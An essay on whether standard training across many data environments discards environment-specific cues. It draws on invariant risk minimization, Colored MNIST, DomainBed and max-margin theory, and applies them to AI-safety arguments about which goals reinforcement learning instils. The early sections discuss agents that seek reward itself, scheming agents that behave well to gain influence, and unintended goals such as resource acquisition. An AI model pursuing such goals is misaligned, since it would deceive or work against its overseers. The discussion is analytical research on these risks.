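# Does Standard Training on Many Environments Discard Environment-Specific Cues?

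## What is the claim, and what would it mean to discard a cue?

The examples used to train a machine-learning model usually come from several sources. A model that reads chest X-rays may learn from five hospitals, a wildlife classifier from a hundred camera sites, and a game-playing agent from many families of levels. Researchers call each source an environment, or domain, and each has its own statistics. Some patterns hold in every environment, while others hold at one hospital or camera site and weaken or fail elsewhere. Does ordinary training keep these local patterns, or is variety in the data enough to make the model discard them?

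*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. A neural network trained on these photographs can reach a low error by labeling green scenes "cow" and beige scenes "camel", but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

Now suppose the pictures come in two batches from two countries, with 80% of the cows on grass in one and 90% in the other. The animal's shape is an invariant feature because it has the same relation to the right answer in both countries. The grass is an environment-specific cue, or "cue" for short, which is a property whose relation to the right answer changes between environments, though it may be predictive in most of them. The literature usually calls this a "spurious feature", which is a little misleading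 here because grass is good evidence of a cow in both countries.

### The invariance argument

The same question turns up in writing about advanced AI, with goals in the place of image features. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned an agent a high score, the reward. An agent that comes out of it might pursue reward itself, or the task its designers had in mind, or some proxy that merely went along with reward during training. The invariance argument holds that enough variety narrows this down:

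1. Training covers many environments that differ from one another.
2. A goal tied to the cues of one environment earns less reward in the others.
3. Training weakens whatever earns less reward, and so removes such goals.
4. What remains is a goal tied to what all the environments share, such as reward itself.

Thane Ruthenis gives a full and unusually strong statement of the claim in the essay *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*. A wrapper-mind is an agent whose whole machinery serves one fixed goal. Ruthenis calls the reward function R and grants that an agent in a simple environment doesn't need to represent R, because shallow rules of thumb do about as well and run faster. But Ruthenis argues that rules of thumb will fail if the training environment is very complex and very diverse, or if the agent sometimes jumps between many different environments and sometimes lands in one it has never seen.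 Whatever proxy they serve, there will be "at least one environment where it decouples from" R. That is premise 2 in its strongest form. Ruthenis then states premise 3, that every goal other than R distracts from R, eventually causes a failure, and gets corrected away, "with update-strength proportional to how distracting a goal is". Ruthenis concludes that training on a sufficiently diverse set of environments would necessarily find an agent that pursues R.

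Ruthenis hedges this more than the word "necessarily" suggests. The essay describes a direction of movement that depends on the path taken, and the movement may stop halfway, as it may have in humans. It also predicts that stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights after each batch of examples to reduce its error, would fail badly at installing a goal that somebody had chosen. In the discussion beneath *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, the claim is that the learned goal is at least a proxy for R and gets closer to R as the environments grow more diverse. Only an idealized process, with full diversity and no remaining error, would single out R exactly.

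How diverse is diverse enough? A commenter there objected that the argument threatens to go round in a circle. If an agent comes out with some other goal, a defender can always reply that the environments were not varied enough, and then no outcome could count against the claim. This seems right as far as the first version goes. Ruthenis answered with a definition of diversity that does not mention the outcome: training is sufficiently diverse when the rules of thumb needed to cope with all of it would not fit into the agent's limited memory, so that the agent has to produce new ones as it goes. One could at least try to check that. (The commenter accepted the definition and still doubted the conclusion, since machinery for producing new rules could serve any goal the agent happened to have.)

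*Fitness-Seekers*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a milder claim using a different argument. The post is about systems that pursue reward or something close to it, such as being chosen for deployment. It suggests that a single goal that applies in all contexts "might be favored because widely-applicable cognitive patterns get reinforced across more circumstances". It lists regularization (pressure during training towards simpler solutions) and Occam's razor as other possible reasons.

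The two mechanisms make different predictions. Ruthenis relies on correction, in which training pushes against the narrow goal when it fails in some environment. Redwood Research relies on practice, in which training strengthens the general pattern more often because it is active in every environment. If a habit helps in one environment and does no harm in the others, correction would not weaken it, while practice would leave it weaker than the general pattern but would not remove it.

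Redwood Research also says that such systems are far from certain to arrive. It describes three kinds of motivation that would do about equally well in training: seeking reward or something near it, scheming (behaving well in order to gain influence for some further end), and what the post calls kludges, bundles of narrower motivations that together produce the same high-scoring behaviour. Since all three score about the same, some other property of the training process must determine which one develops.

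*Physics of RL*, an essay on how reward-seeking might emerge, describes an extreme case of the kludge, in which a model memorises a table of which action earns reward in which situation. Such a model could go on earning high reward without ever representing reward, even if training never ended. This leaves a gap between premise 3 and premise 4. Even if training removes every goal that earns less reward somewhere, it could leave a patchwork of local habits, each active only where it earns reward, because the patchwork earns no less anywhere. To rule this out, the argument must also assume that training favours one general solution over many local ones that work equally well.

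Another weakness of premise 4 is that environments share more than reward. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, accept the core of the argument. All else equal, they expect a system to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward, and a wider range of tasks to break many of the accidental correlations. But some might survive. Their example is acquiring resources, which so many real tasks require that training could repeatedly reinforce it as a goal in its own right. That goal would be invariant across environments, or nearly so, even though nobody intended it.

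So the argument's conclusion could be good or bad news. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same idea as a remedy, suggesting more diverse training so that the agent "learns to distinguish the reward from proxies". For Ruthenis, the result is an agent that sacrifices everything else to R. Both views need premises 2 and 3 to hold in actual training runs.

### Why classifiers are the nearest test

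An agent's goal is hard to measure because researchers have to infer it from behaviour, often without knowing which proxies were available during training. Image classifiers are much easier to study. Domain generalization, the problem of training on several environments and performing well in an unseen one, has the same structure as premises 1 to 3. The correct label corresponds to reward, and a feature that the classifier relies on corresponds to a goal. Experimenters can plant the cue themselves, set its strength in each environment, and keep one environment out of training (the held-out environment) to see what happens when the cue no longer predicts the label. Classifiers don't pursue goals or choose their own data, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about agents. But if variety alone is enough to make training discard environment-specific cues, classifiers should discard them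 too.

The ordinary method is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It minimizes the average error over all the training data and ignores which environment each example came from. Write Lₑ(f) for the average error of a model f in environment e. With m environments of equal size, ERM looks for the f that makes

(L₁(f) + L₂(f) + … + Lₘ(f)) / m

as small as possible. Domain generalization, as Arjovsky and colleagues set it up, asks for something else: the largest Lₑ(f) over all the environments that could occur should be small, and they let "all" range over hypothetical ones, including a world in which somebody has switched off the Sun. An average over a few known places and a maximum over all possible places are different targets. Nothing in the definitions guarantees that a model which hits the first will hit the second.

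They make "invariant" exact with a small model. X₁ is random, with variance σ². The target Y is X₁ plus noise of the same variance, and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. So X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂, much as being a cow causes a photograph to contain grass. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X₁ alone is 1 in both environments. For predicting Y from X₂ alone, it is σ²/(σ² + ½), or about 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second.

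X₁ is therefore the invariant feature and X₂ the cue. The gap between 0.952 and 0.976 is small, and X₂ is an excellent predictor within these two environments. But a new environment may set X₂ to a million regardless of Y, and any model that puts noticeable weight on X₂ would be useless there. More generally, a feature is invariant if examples with the same value of the feature have the same average answer in every environment. An invariant feature isn't necessarily helpful, since a model that ignores its input also meets this condition but predicts almost nothing.

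There are many invariance-seeking methods, which use environment labels to favour features whose relation to the answer does not change between environments. The best known is invariant risk minimization (IRM), proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, which looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues object that ordinary practice throws the environment labels away. For example, the NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of the popular MNIST version shuffled it so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. After the shuffle, one cannot tell from the data which regularities were stable from one writer to the next.

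ERM trains on data of this kind without using any record of where each example came from. It can therefore lose a cue only through the errors that the cue causes, or because something about the network or the procedure happens to favour another solution. The invariance argument relies on the same two routes and doesn't require environment labels or a special penalty, so the behaviour of plain ERM is more direct evidence about it than the success or failure of IRM.

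### What "discard" could mean

Suppose a network has learned from the two countries' photographs and someone reports that it has discarded the grass. The report could mean any of three things, and an experiment that establishes one may not settle the others.

In the weakest sense, a network discards a cue if it doesn't use the cue in the training environments. For example, if we replace the grass with sand in photographs from the two countries and leave the cow unchanged, the network's answers stay the same.

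A stronger claim is that the network does not use the cue in new environments, so the same swap makes no difference in photographs from a third country that it has never seen. This does not follow from the weaker claim. The cows in the first two countries may have stood close enough to the camera for the network to classify them by their outlines, while those in the third are small and half hidden by fog. The network may then rely on the grass, even though the grass never changed its decisions before. A further complication is that some environments are recognisable, meaning that the model can identify them from its input, for instance because the same fence post appears in every picture from one camera site. A network could in principle rely on grass where it sees the fence post and ignore grass everywhere else.

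The strongest claim is that the network no longer represents the cue at all. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the cue from the network's activations. If a probe can still reliably tell grass from sand, the activations contain that information, whether or not it affects the network's answer.

The small model above can illustrate the difference between a cue that is unused and one that is not represented. Arjovsky and colleagues split a predictor into a representation, which turns the input into internal features, and a classifier, which turns those features into an answer. Suppose the representation leaves X₁ unchanged and multiplies X₂ by some number c, and the classifier gives weight 1 to the first feature and 0 to the second. The output is then X₁ for any c. If c = 0, the cue X₂ is absent from the representation, but if c = 5, it is still there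 and the classifier gives it no weight.

Retraining the classifier can distinguish these two predictors, although no test of their outputs can. A new classifier can use the cue immediately if c = 5 but cannot use it if c = 0. IRM requires c = 0 in this example, while ERM does not. If X₂ were available, the best classifier would give it a different weight in each environment, so no single classifier would be optimal in both.

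Ruthenis wants an agent that keeps pursuing R in unfamiliar situations, so the invariance argument requires that the cue or proxy go unused in new environments, but it can remain in the network. An agent may know what used to earn reward in one environment and have no inclination to pursue it. Absence from the network would matter if later training or a change of circumstances could make the agent pursue the old proxy again. Redwood Research suggests that reasoning never used in training might atrophy, though the remark concerns the extra calculation that scheming requires, not cues.

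### Mixed together or one at a time

There are also two ways to train on many environments. In pooled training, every update averages over examples from all environments. This is how practitioners usually run ERM, with the data shuffled. In environment-switched training, each update or phase of training uses data from only one environment. If grass is a good cue in eight countries and a bad one in two, a pooled update depends on the average over all ten, while a switched update depends only on the current country, so the weight on grass rises during some updates and falls during others.

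Writing about advanced AI often describes training in which the environment changes over time, as with a shifting curriculum or an agent that moves from one world to the next. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* introduces an agent that jumps between environments with the words "Or, equivalently", which implies that training on a sequence of different environments has the same effect as training on one very diverse environment. That may be true, but it is an empirical assumption about how networks learn. Most domain generalization experiments pool their environments, so they test the argument for mixtures but not for sequences.

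## Which cues does pooled training keep, and which does it drop?

When environments supply different shares of the training data, the average error that ERM minimizes is a weighted one. With a fraction wₑ of the examples from environment e, it becomes

w₁L₁(f) + w₂L₂(f) + … + wₘLₘ(f)

which is how Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, write it. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the best f under the usual classification loss gives, for each input, the probability of each answer in the whole mixture. A cue can therefore affect the solution only through its record in the mixture.

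Suppose grass goes with the right answer in 90% of the photographs from nine countries and in 10% of those from a tenth, and every country supplies equally many. Over the whole collection, grass is right 82% of the time. If it had been right 82% of the time in each of the ten countries, the pooled counts would have been the same, and so would the best model. Grass would be an invariant feature in that second collection, while in the first it is a cue that reverses in one country. The ERM objective has the same minimum for both. (This assumes that the photographs do not reveal the country, and that the rest of the picture relates to the answer in the same way everywhere.)

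Pooled training can put nearly all the weight on a cue that changes between environments. In a small model from Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ causes the target Y, and Y causes the cue X₂. In an environment with variance σ², the best regression on both variables has coefficients of 1/(σ² + 1) for X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) for X₂. Pooling the environments with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 in equal parts gives the same coefficients as σ² = 15, which are 1/16 for X₁ and 15/16 for X₂. A new environment may set X₂ to a million.

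Changing the proportions of the two environments barely reduces the model's reliance on X₂, because the average variance stays between 10 and 20, which keeps the coefficient on X₂ between 0.91 and 0.95. Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that, under some technical conditions, minimizing the worst error over the training environments gives a stationary point of some weighted average of the errors, meaning that small changes to the model no longer lower that average. So methods that minimize the worst error keep X₂ as well.

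### Colored MNIST

In Colored MNIST, a two-class problem that Arjovsky and colleagues made from the MNIST digits, an invariant feature (digit shape) competes directly with a cue (colour). Digits 0 to 4 form one class and digits 5 to 9 the other. They flip the labels of a random quarter of the images, so a classifier that recognised every digit would still be right only 75% of the time. They then colour each image red or green so that colour matches the resulting label 90% of the time in one environment, 80% in another and 10% in the third.

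Comparing the features' log-odds gives the best pooled classifier. If a feature matches the label with probability p, its log-odds is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero for a useless feature and negative for one that is usually wrong. Shape has p = 0.75 in every environment, so its log-odds is ln 3, or 1.10. The colour of an image depends on its final label and not on its digit, so the two features are independent given the label, and their log-odds add. The two classes are about equally common, so class frequency favours neither label. When shape and colour indicate different labels, the best classifier follows the feature with the larger log-odds.

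In the two training environments, colour matches the label 90% and 80% of the time. The average is 85%, which gives colour a log-odds of 1.73. When shape and colour agree, their log-odds add up to 2.83, and the shared answer has a 94% chance of being right. When they disagree, colour's log-odds exceed shape's by 0.64, and colour's answer has a 65% chance of being right. The best classifier therefore always gives the answer that colour indicates, and shape affects only its confidence. This classifier scores 85% in training and 10% in the environment where colour usually indicates the wrong answer.

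The other two training pairs include the environment in which colour usually misleads, and the result changes completely:

| Colour match in the two training environments | Average | Log-odds of colour | Log-odds of shape | Colour match in the held-out environment | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 85% | 1.73 | 1.10 | 10% | 10% | 10.0% |
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 0 | 1.10 | 80% | 75% | 73.2% |
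| 80% and 10% | 45% | −0.20 | 1.10 | 90% | 75% | 72.7% |

The measured scores come from the first version of DomainBed, a benchmark for domain generalization that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built to compare many methods under equal conditions. These are their ERM results, with training settings chosen by accuracy on spare examples from the training environments. The predicted mean is 53.3% and the measured mean is 52.0%. (Their description of the dataset has a colour setting that corresponds to 70% where their results have 80%. The predictions are the same either way.)

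Most of the remaining gap arises because networks misclassify some digits. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network on grayscale versions of the images, so that it could not use colour, and it scored 73.0% in the held-out environment. Replacing 75% with 73% in the two lower rows gives a predicted mean of 52.0%.

Their own ERM network, trained on the first pair, scored 87.4% on its training images and 17.1% in the held-out environment. No classifier can average more than 85% on fresh images from those two training environments, so the network must have memorized some of the training images. Memorization may also explain why it followed colour slightly less closely than the ideal classifier would. Even when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the training settings by accuracy in the held-out environment itself, ERM reached only 30.0% there, far below 75%.

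ERM keeps colour in the first pair because a classifier that used only shape would lose ten points of accuracy in training. Unlike ERM, IRM can favour a classifier with lower training accuracy. The IRM network of Arjovsky and colleagues scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the held-out environment.

Pooled training can keep a cue that fails in one of the training environments. This contradicts the third premise of the invariance argument, that training weakens, and so removes, whatever earns less reward in some environment. In the ten-country example, suppose that a cow's outline identifies it only 75% of the time, perhaps because of fog. Grass is right 82% of the time overall, so the best pooled classifier relies on grass. It is then wrong on 90% of the photographs from the tenth country, even though that country was part of its training. The errors there reduce its reliance on grass, but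 the successes in the other nine countries increase it more. Training removes a cue only if the cue fails often enough, over enough of the data, to become less useful than the alternative.

Variety can also remove a cue that is excellent in every environment. In the pair where colour matches the label 90% and 10% of the time, colour is a better guide than shape in both environments if one knows which environment an image comes from, because the colour rule can be reversed in the second. Pooling makes the two opposite correlations cancel, but only while the network cannot distinguish the environments.

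In the last row of the table, "drop" means only that colour never changes the best classifier's answers, since with a log-odds of −0.20 it still changes the classifier's confidence.

### When the invariant feature is always right

Defenders of the invariance argument could fairly object that Colored MNIST is an unfair test. Its invariant feature is wrong a quarter of the time, whereas the goal of pursuing reward itself always matches reward. An invariant feature that predicts the label perfectly would be a better comparison.

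As p approaches 1, the log-odds of the invariant feature grow without limit, so no cue that is sometimes wrong can outweigh it. When p reaches 1, the invariant feature fully determines the label, so the cue adds no information, and following it where the two conflict only adds errors. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) state in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the best classifier for the training data is therefore also the best in every environment where only the relation between cue and label has changed.

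This case is common. In Waterbirds, a standard test in which a network sorts pictures of birds into waterbirds and landbirds, the bird's body determines the label and the background is the cue. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that Colored MNIST is the only one of their seven datasets in which the environment influences the true relation between image and label. In the other six, the environment changes how the images look but probably not the correct label for a given image. In an imagined dialogue between two students, Arjovsky and colleagues grant that ERM could achieve invariance when some available model makes no errors, although it would need data from many environments.

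If a model can already predict the label perfectly from an invariant feature, using another cue that correlates with the label may not reduce the error. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) therefore makes too strong a claim when it states, as part of a theorem, that ERM on a single training environment will use any cue that correlates with the label there because using it reduces the error.

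So far this favours the invariance argument, because in principle a single conflict between the cue and a perfect invariant feature is enough to make relying on the cue harmful. But this applies to the best possible classifier given unlimited data, and real training runs often produce a different one.

### Why training can still lean on the cue

One reason is that networks tend to learn simple features first. A line of work on this "simplicity bias" typically assumes that the cue and the invariant feature both predict the training labels perfectly but the cue is easier to learn, according to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020). Training error is then the same whichever feature the network uses, and training settles on the easier one. Puli and colleagues cite two such results. Shah and colleagues (2020) proved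 that neural networks learn a linear function before a non-linear one in the first pass over the data. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) showed that networks can rely on a feature that a linear rule can extract, even when a non-linear feature predicts better.

Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes only the beginning of training. They argue that it doesn't explain why a network keeps relying on grass instead of later learning the cow's outline, even though grass gives the wrong answer for some cows. It also can't explain why a network relies on one feature over another when both are equally simple.

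The usual loss, log-loss, depends on the margin of each example. If the two answers are coded as y = +1 and y = −1, and the sign of the model's score is its answer, the margin is y times the score. It is positive when the answer is right and large when the model is also confident. Log-loss is ln(1 + exp(−margin)), which keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero, so training continues to raise the margins after the last error has disappeared. Linear models trained this way on data they can classify perfectly move towards the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every example a margin of at least 1. Whether training drops a cue therefore depends on whether the max-margin classifier uses it, and on how long training takes to get close to that classifier.

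**Slow forgetting.** Nagarajan and colleagues begin with a deliberately easy task. Each example has an invariant feature equal to y and a cue that equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The model's score is a times the invariant feature plus b times the cue. The margin is a + b when the cue is right and a − b when it is wrong. Any use of the cue lowers one of these margins, so the max-margin classifier has b = 0 however often the cue is right. In the limit of infinite training, the model ignores the cue.

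Finite training behaves differently. At the start, all examples have about the same loss, and the first update raises a in proportion to 1 and b in proportion to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. With p = 0.9, the cue gets 80% as large a push as the perfect feature. Later updates do not undo this. Under the exponential loss exp(−margin), which behaves much like log-loss here, b stops moving when the examples that raise it balance those that lower it:

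p · exp(−b) = (1 − p) · exp(b), which gives b = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)).

That is half the log-odds of the cue, the same quantity that determined the result on Colored MNIST. From then on b stays constant while a grows roughly as the logarithm of training time t, so the weight on the perfect feature outgrows the weight on the cue, which never returns to zero. With p = 0.9, b settles at 1.10, and a takes about 100,000 units of training time (updates times step size) to reach ten times b and about six billion to reach twenty times b. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the cue's relative influence shrinks at this rate, as 1/ln t, in a family of easy tasks, and that it shrinks more slowly the more often the cue is right.

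The leftover weight does little harm in this small example. Once a is larger than b, the model gives the right answer even where the cue is misleading. It fails in a new environment only if the cue is much stronger there than in training, or the invariant feature is weaker.

The effect does show up in neural networks. Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every image in a set, one with an added cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. They repeated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Repetition adds no new images, so it leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged. Yet networks trained on the lopsided data did worse than networks trained on the balanced data when the experimenters changed the cue's strength and its relation to the label. This happened with a simple network on MNIST digits and with a ResNet, a common image network,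 on CIFAR-10's small photographs.

Real data also differ from the easy task by including hard examples, which change the max-margin classifier itself. Some cows are hard to recognise by their outlines, and a larger collection contains more of them. Nagarajan and colleagues found on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that the weights needed to give every example a margin of 1 grow with the number of examples. The model can keep its weights smaller by using grass for the majority of cows, which stand on it, and learning outlines only well enough to handle the minority that don't.

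They turn this into a bound. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the minority by invariant features alone, divided by the size needed to fit all the examples that way. If the cue takes the values +1 and −1, the weight that the max-margin classifier puts on it lies between

1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1.

When the cue is right half the time, the minority is as large as the majority, r is close to 1, and the upper limit forces the weight on the cue towards zero. When exceptions are rare, r is small and the lower limit constrains the weight instead. If r is below 1/16, the weight exceeds ½, and reversing the cue turns a margin of 1 negative, causing an error. They tested this on a version of MNIST with a cue that was always wrong at test time. The max-margin classifier's accuracy fell steadily as they raised the cue's match rate in training from 50% to 100%.

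Nagarajan and colleagues also prove that, in their family of easy tasks, a linear model does not rely on the cue at all if neither of these two effects is present. This supports the view that standard training can discard such cues, but they warn that harder tasks and deeper networks introduce other ways to fail.

**Memorized exceptions.** Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, each consisting of 300 numbers. One number, the invariant feature, was the label itself. Another was the cue, which matched the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large as the invariant feature. The other 298 were random noise. A model that used only the invariant feature would have been perfect everywhere. The trained model got every training example right but scored below 40% on data where the cue matched the label only 10% of the time. More training would not have helped, because the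 model had already made 50,000 passes over the data and its training loss was around one billionth.

The max-margin classifier relies on the cue partly because of the cue's scale. A weight of 0.1 on a number of size 10 adds as much to the score as a weight of 1 on a number of size 1. Since the classifier minimizes the sum of squared weights, using the cue adds 0.01 to that sum, while using the perfect feature adds 1. The cue gives the wrong answer for about 100 of the 1,000 examples, but the model can learn to recognise those examples by their noise. If each noise weight is a sum of those examples' noise values, multiplied by their labels, their margins rise in proportion to the number of noise coordinates d. The margins of the other examples shift at random, and only in proportion to √d. With enough noise coordinates, using the cue and memorizing the exceptions requires a smaller sum of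 squared weights than switching to the perfect feature.

Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the cue than on the perfect feature when the cue contradicts fewer than a tenth of the examples, there are enough noise coordinates for the number of such examples, and the cue is large enough. The theorem also covers models with fewer weights than training examples, which people often assume are safe from this problem. On new examples where the cue is wrong, such a model does worse than guessing, since the noise it memorized doesn't recur.

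This bears on the third premise of the invariance argument. The cue causes errors, and training corrects them by adding exceptions for the particular examples. Once the model gets every training example right, almost no error remains to reduce its reliance on the cue. The result is a small version of the patchwork of local habits that the argument had to rule out.

According to Puli and colleagues, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) concluded that ERM learns only the perfect feature in a similar linear task. Unlike the inputs in Puli and colleagues' task, the inputs in that task contain no noise coordinates that a model could use to memorize exceptions. Photographs are full of incidental detail, so the version with noise looks closer to practice. Puli and colleagues also caution that some weight on a cue need not hurt, and give an example in which a model with such a weight still scores 100% on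 test data.

If large margins are the problem, a different loss should help even when the data stay the same. A model that reads only a perfect feature can give every example the same margin, whereas a model that leans on a cue tends to have larger margins where the cue is right. So Puli and colleagues tried four losses that stop rewarding a margin once it is large enough. They measured accuracy on the worst group, meaning the combination of label and cue on which a model does worst, such as waterbirds in front of land:

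| Dataset | Task and cue | Ordinary ERM | Four altered losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird; background | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
| CelebA | blond hair or not; gender | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
| CivilComments | toxic comment or not; mention of a demographic group | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% |

Each figure averages only two training runs, so small differences mean little, but all four losses beat ERM on all three datasets. ERM's own worst-group accuracy on CelebA changed by more than 20 points with the learning rate (the step size of the updates) and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights), even though the images were the same. So the variety in the data cannot by itself determine how far a network relies on a cue.

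### The average-usefulness rule

These cases suggest that pooled training keeps a cue if, on average over the training mixture, the cue still improves the predictions that the model can make from the other features it has learned. A cue's value therefore depends on what the model has learned so far, as well as on the mixture. Grass adds nothing for a model that recognises every cow by its outline, but it adds a great deal early in training, when the model recognises hardly any cows that way.

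For two independent features like those in Colored MNIST, the rule becomes a comparison of log-odds. An invariant feature that is right with probability q determines the prediction as long as the cue's average match rate lies between 1 − q and q. Outside that range, the cue does. The average is taken over examples, not environments, so an environment where the cue points the other way barely changes it if that environment supplies only 1% of the data, however badly the cue fails there.

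The comparison requires the features to be independent given the label. Otherwise their log-odds do not add, and a cue may repeat what the invariant feature already provides. The model must also be unable to recognise the environment, or it can learn when to use the cue. Finally, training must come close to the best classifier for the mixture, with enough data that the model cannot rely on memorising exceptions.

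The last condition is the hardest to meet when the invariant feature predicts the label perfectly. The best classifier then ignores any cue that ever conflicts with that feature, as expected from the invariance argument. But when conflicts are rarer, a network has fewer exceptions to memorize, and any leftover weight on the cue takes longer to fade. A cue that is right 99% of the time is therefore much harder to remove than one that is right 60% of the time, even though neither helps a model that has fully learned the invariant feature.

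## What did the benchmarks find, and does a tie show that ordinary training finds invariance?

Researchers can calculate how far the best pooled classifier relies on colour in Colored MNIST. They can't do the same for ordinary photographs, because nobody knows which cues the photographs contain or how often each one predicts the label correctly. Instead, they use benchmarks, training many methods on the same environments and comparing their accuracy in a held-out environment. If ERM keeps harmful cues and invariance-seeking methods drop them, the invariance-seeking methods should be more accurate there.

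For years, new methods reported gains, but the papers used different datasets, networks and rules for choosing training settings, and some did not explain how they had chosen them. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the methods side by side in DomainBed, most of the apparent progress disappeared. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), a benchmark study of models that combine several kinds of input, credits DomainBed with showing that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation.

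### DomainBed

The 2020 version of DomainBed covers nine methods and seven image datasets. Besides Colored MNIST, it includes Rotated MNIST, whose environments are six angles of rotation. The other five are collections of real images:

- PACS has four environments: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches.
- VLCS combines four older collections of photographs.
- Office-Home shows everyday objects in four styles.
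- Terra Incognita contains pictures of wild animals from camera traps at four locations.
- DomainNet has six styles, 345 classes and almost 590,000 images.

The nine methods include ERM and IRM. Group DRO gives more weight to environments with larger errors, Mixup trains on blends of examples from different environments, and MLDG trains the model to adapt from some training environments to others. The remaining four are designed to make the network's internal features similar across environments. One of them, CORAL, matches the features' means and covariances.

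Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each environment in turn. For every method and held-out environment, they drew 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the strength of any penalty. They ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

The paper compares three rules for choosing among the 20 combinations of settings. Training-environment selection takes the network with the highest accuracy on spare examples from the training environments. Leave-one-out selection trains on all but one of the training environments, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each. Held-out selection uses examples from the held-out environment itself. The paper doesn't treat this last rule as a fair way to compare methods, since it uses the test data, but it shows what a method could do with well-chosen settings.

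With training-environment selection, ERM averaged 67.0%, IRM 66.0% and the best method, CORAL, 67.2%. IRM trailed ERM mainly because of DomainNet, where it scored 35.7% against ERM's 41.2%. On each of the other six datasets, the two differed by at most 1.3 points.

The version published at the ICLR conference in 2021 has 14 methods, 58,000 networks and slightly different figures:

| Version and selection rule | ERM | IRM | CORAL | Highest average |
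|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, training-environment | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
| 2020, leave-one-out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 63.9 | 64.7 (MMD) |
| 2020, held-out | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.1 | 69.4 (MMD) |
| 2021, training-environment | 66.6 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 67.5 (CORAL) |
| 2021, leave-one-out | 63.2 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 (CORAL) |
| 2021, held-out | 68.7 | 66.9 | 69.2 | 69.2 (CORAL) |

(MMD is another of the methods that match features across environments.)

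In the published version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz claim that no method beats ERM by more than one point under any of the three rules, but in their own table CORAL leads ERM by 1.8 points under leave-one-out selection. They also report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant. With three repetitions, this is weak evidence that the methods are equal, but it is good evidence against the large gains that earlier papers had claimed. For instance, a method called RSC scored 87.8% on PACS in its original paper, but 85.2% under DomainBed's conditions, where ERM scored 85.5%.

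### Why the selection rule matters

On Colored MNIST, all nine methods in the 2020 version nearly tie when the held-out environment is the one in which colour usually indicates the wrong class. They score between 10.0% and 10.5% under training-environment selection. Random guessing would score 50%, so all nine must have relied on colour.

The selection rule makes this outcome almost inevitable. A network that follows colour is right on about 85% of the spare training examples, compared with about 73% for one that follows shape. If some of the 20 IRM runs learned to ignore colour, the rule would have rejected them for their lower accuracy. Held-out selection instead favours networks that follow shape. With it, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that IRM reached 65.2% in that environment, MMD 50.2% and ERM 30.0%. Averaged over the three choices of held-out environment, IRM rose to 70.2% and ERM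 to 58.5%.

Leave-one-out selection, which rewards success in an unfamiliar environment without using the test data, lowered ERM's average on Colored MNIST to 34.2%. With only two training environments, this means training on one and evaluating on the other. If colour usually matches the label in one and usually contradicts it in the other, a network that learns either environment well scores 20% or less in the other, while a network that has learned nothing scores 50%. The rule therefore probably selected settings under which training barely worked, which would explain why ERM scored about 46% in the two cases where the training environments conflicted in this way.

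Colored MNIST also accounts for IRM's small lead over ERM under held-out selection in the 2020 version. IRM beat ERM by 11.7 points on that dataset and trailed it by a total of 10.7 points on the other six. In the published version, IRM still led by 9.9 points on Colored MNIST, but it trailed by so much elsewhere, especially on DomainNet, that its average fell below ERM's.

Ties are also to be expected because, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out, most of the rival methods behave like ERM under some settings, such as a penalty of zero. In their search, the strength of IRM's penalty ranged from 0.1 to 100,000. When using a cue raises accuracy in the training environments, training-environment selection tends to favour weaker penalties, so the benchmark may be comparing ERM with something close to ERM.

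### Later benchmarks

DomainBed's datasets are not very realistic, since someone who wanted to classify cartoons would simply collect labelled cartoons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concede this limitation and suggest medical images from different hospitals as a better test. WILDS (2021), a collection of ten datasets with shifts that occur in real use, includes such a test, called Camelyon17. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), its training images come from three hospitals and its test images from a fourth. The way a hospital stains its tissue slides is a natural environment-specific cue. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* reports that WILDS showed large losses of accuracy under natural shifts, even for methods that do very well on synthetic tasks. So IRM's success on Colored MNIST, which already depended on held-out selection, is a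 poor guide to how such methods do on hospital slides.

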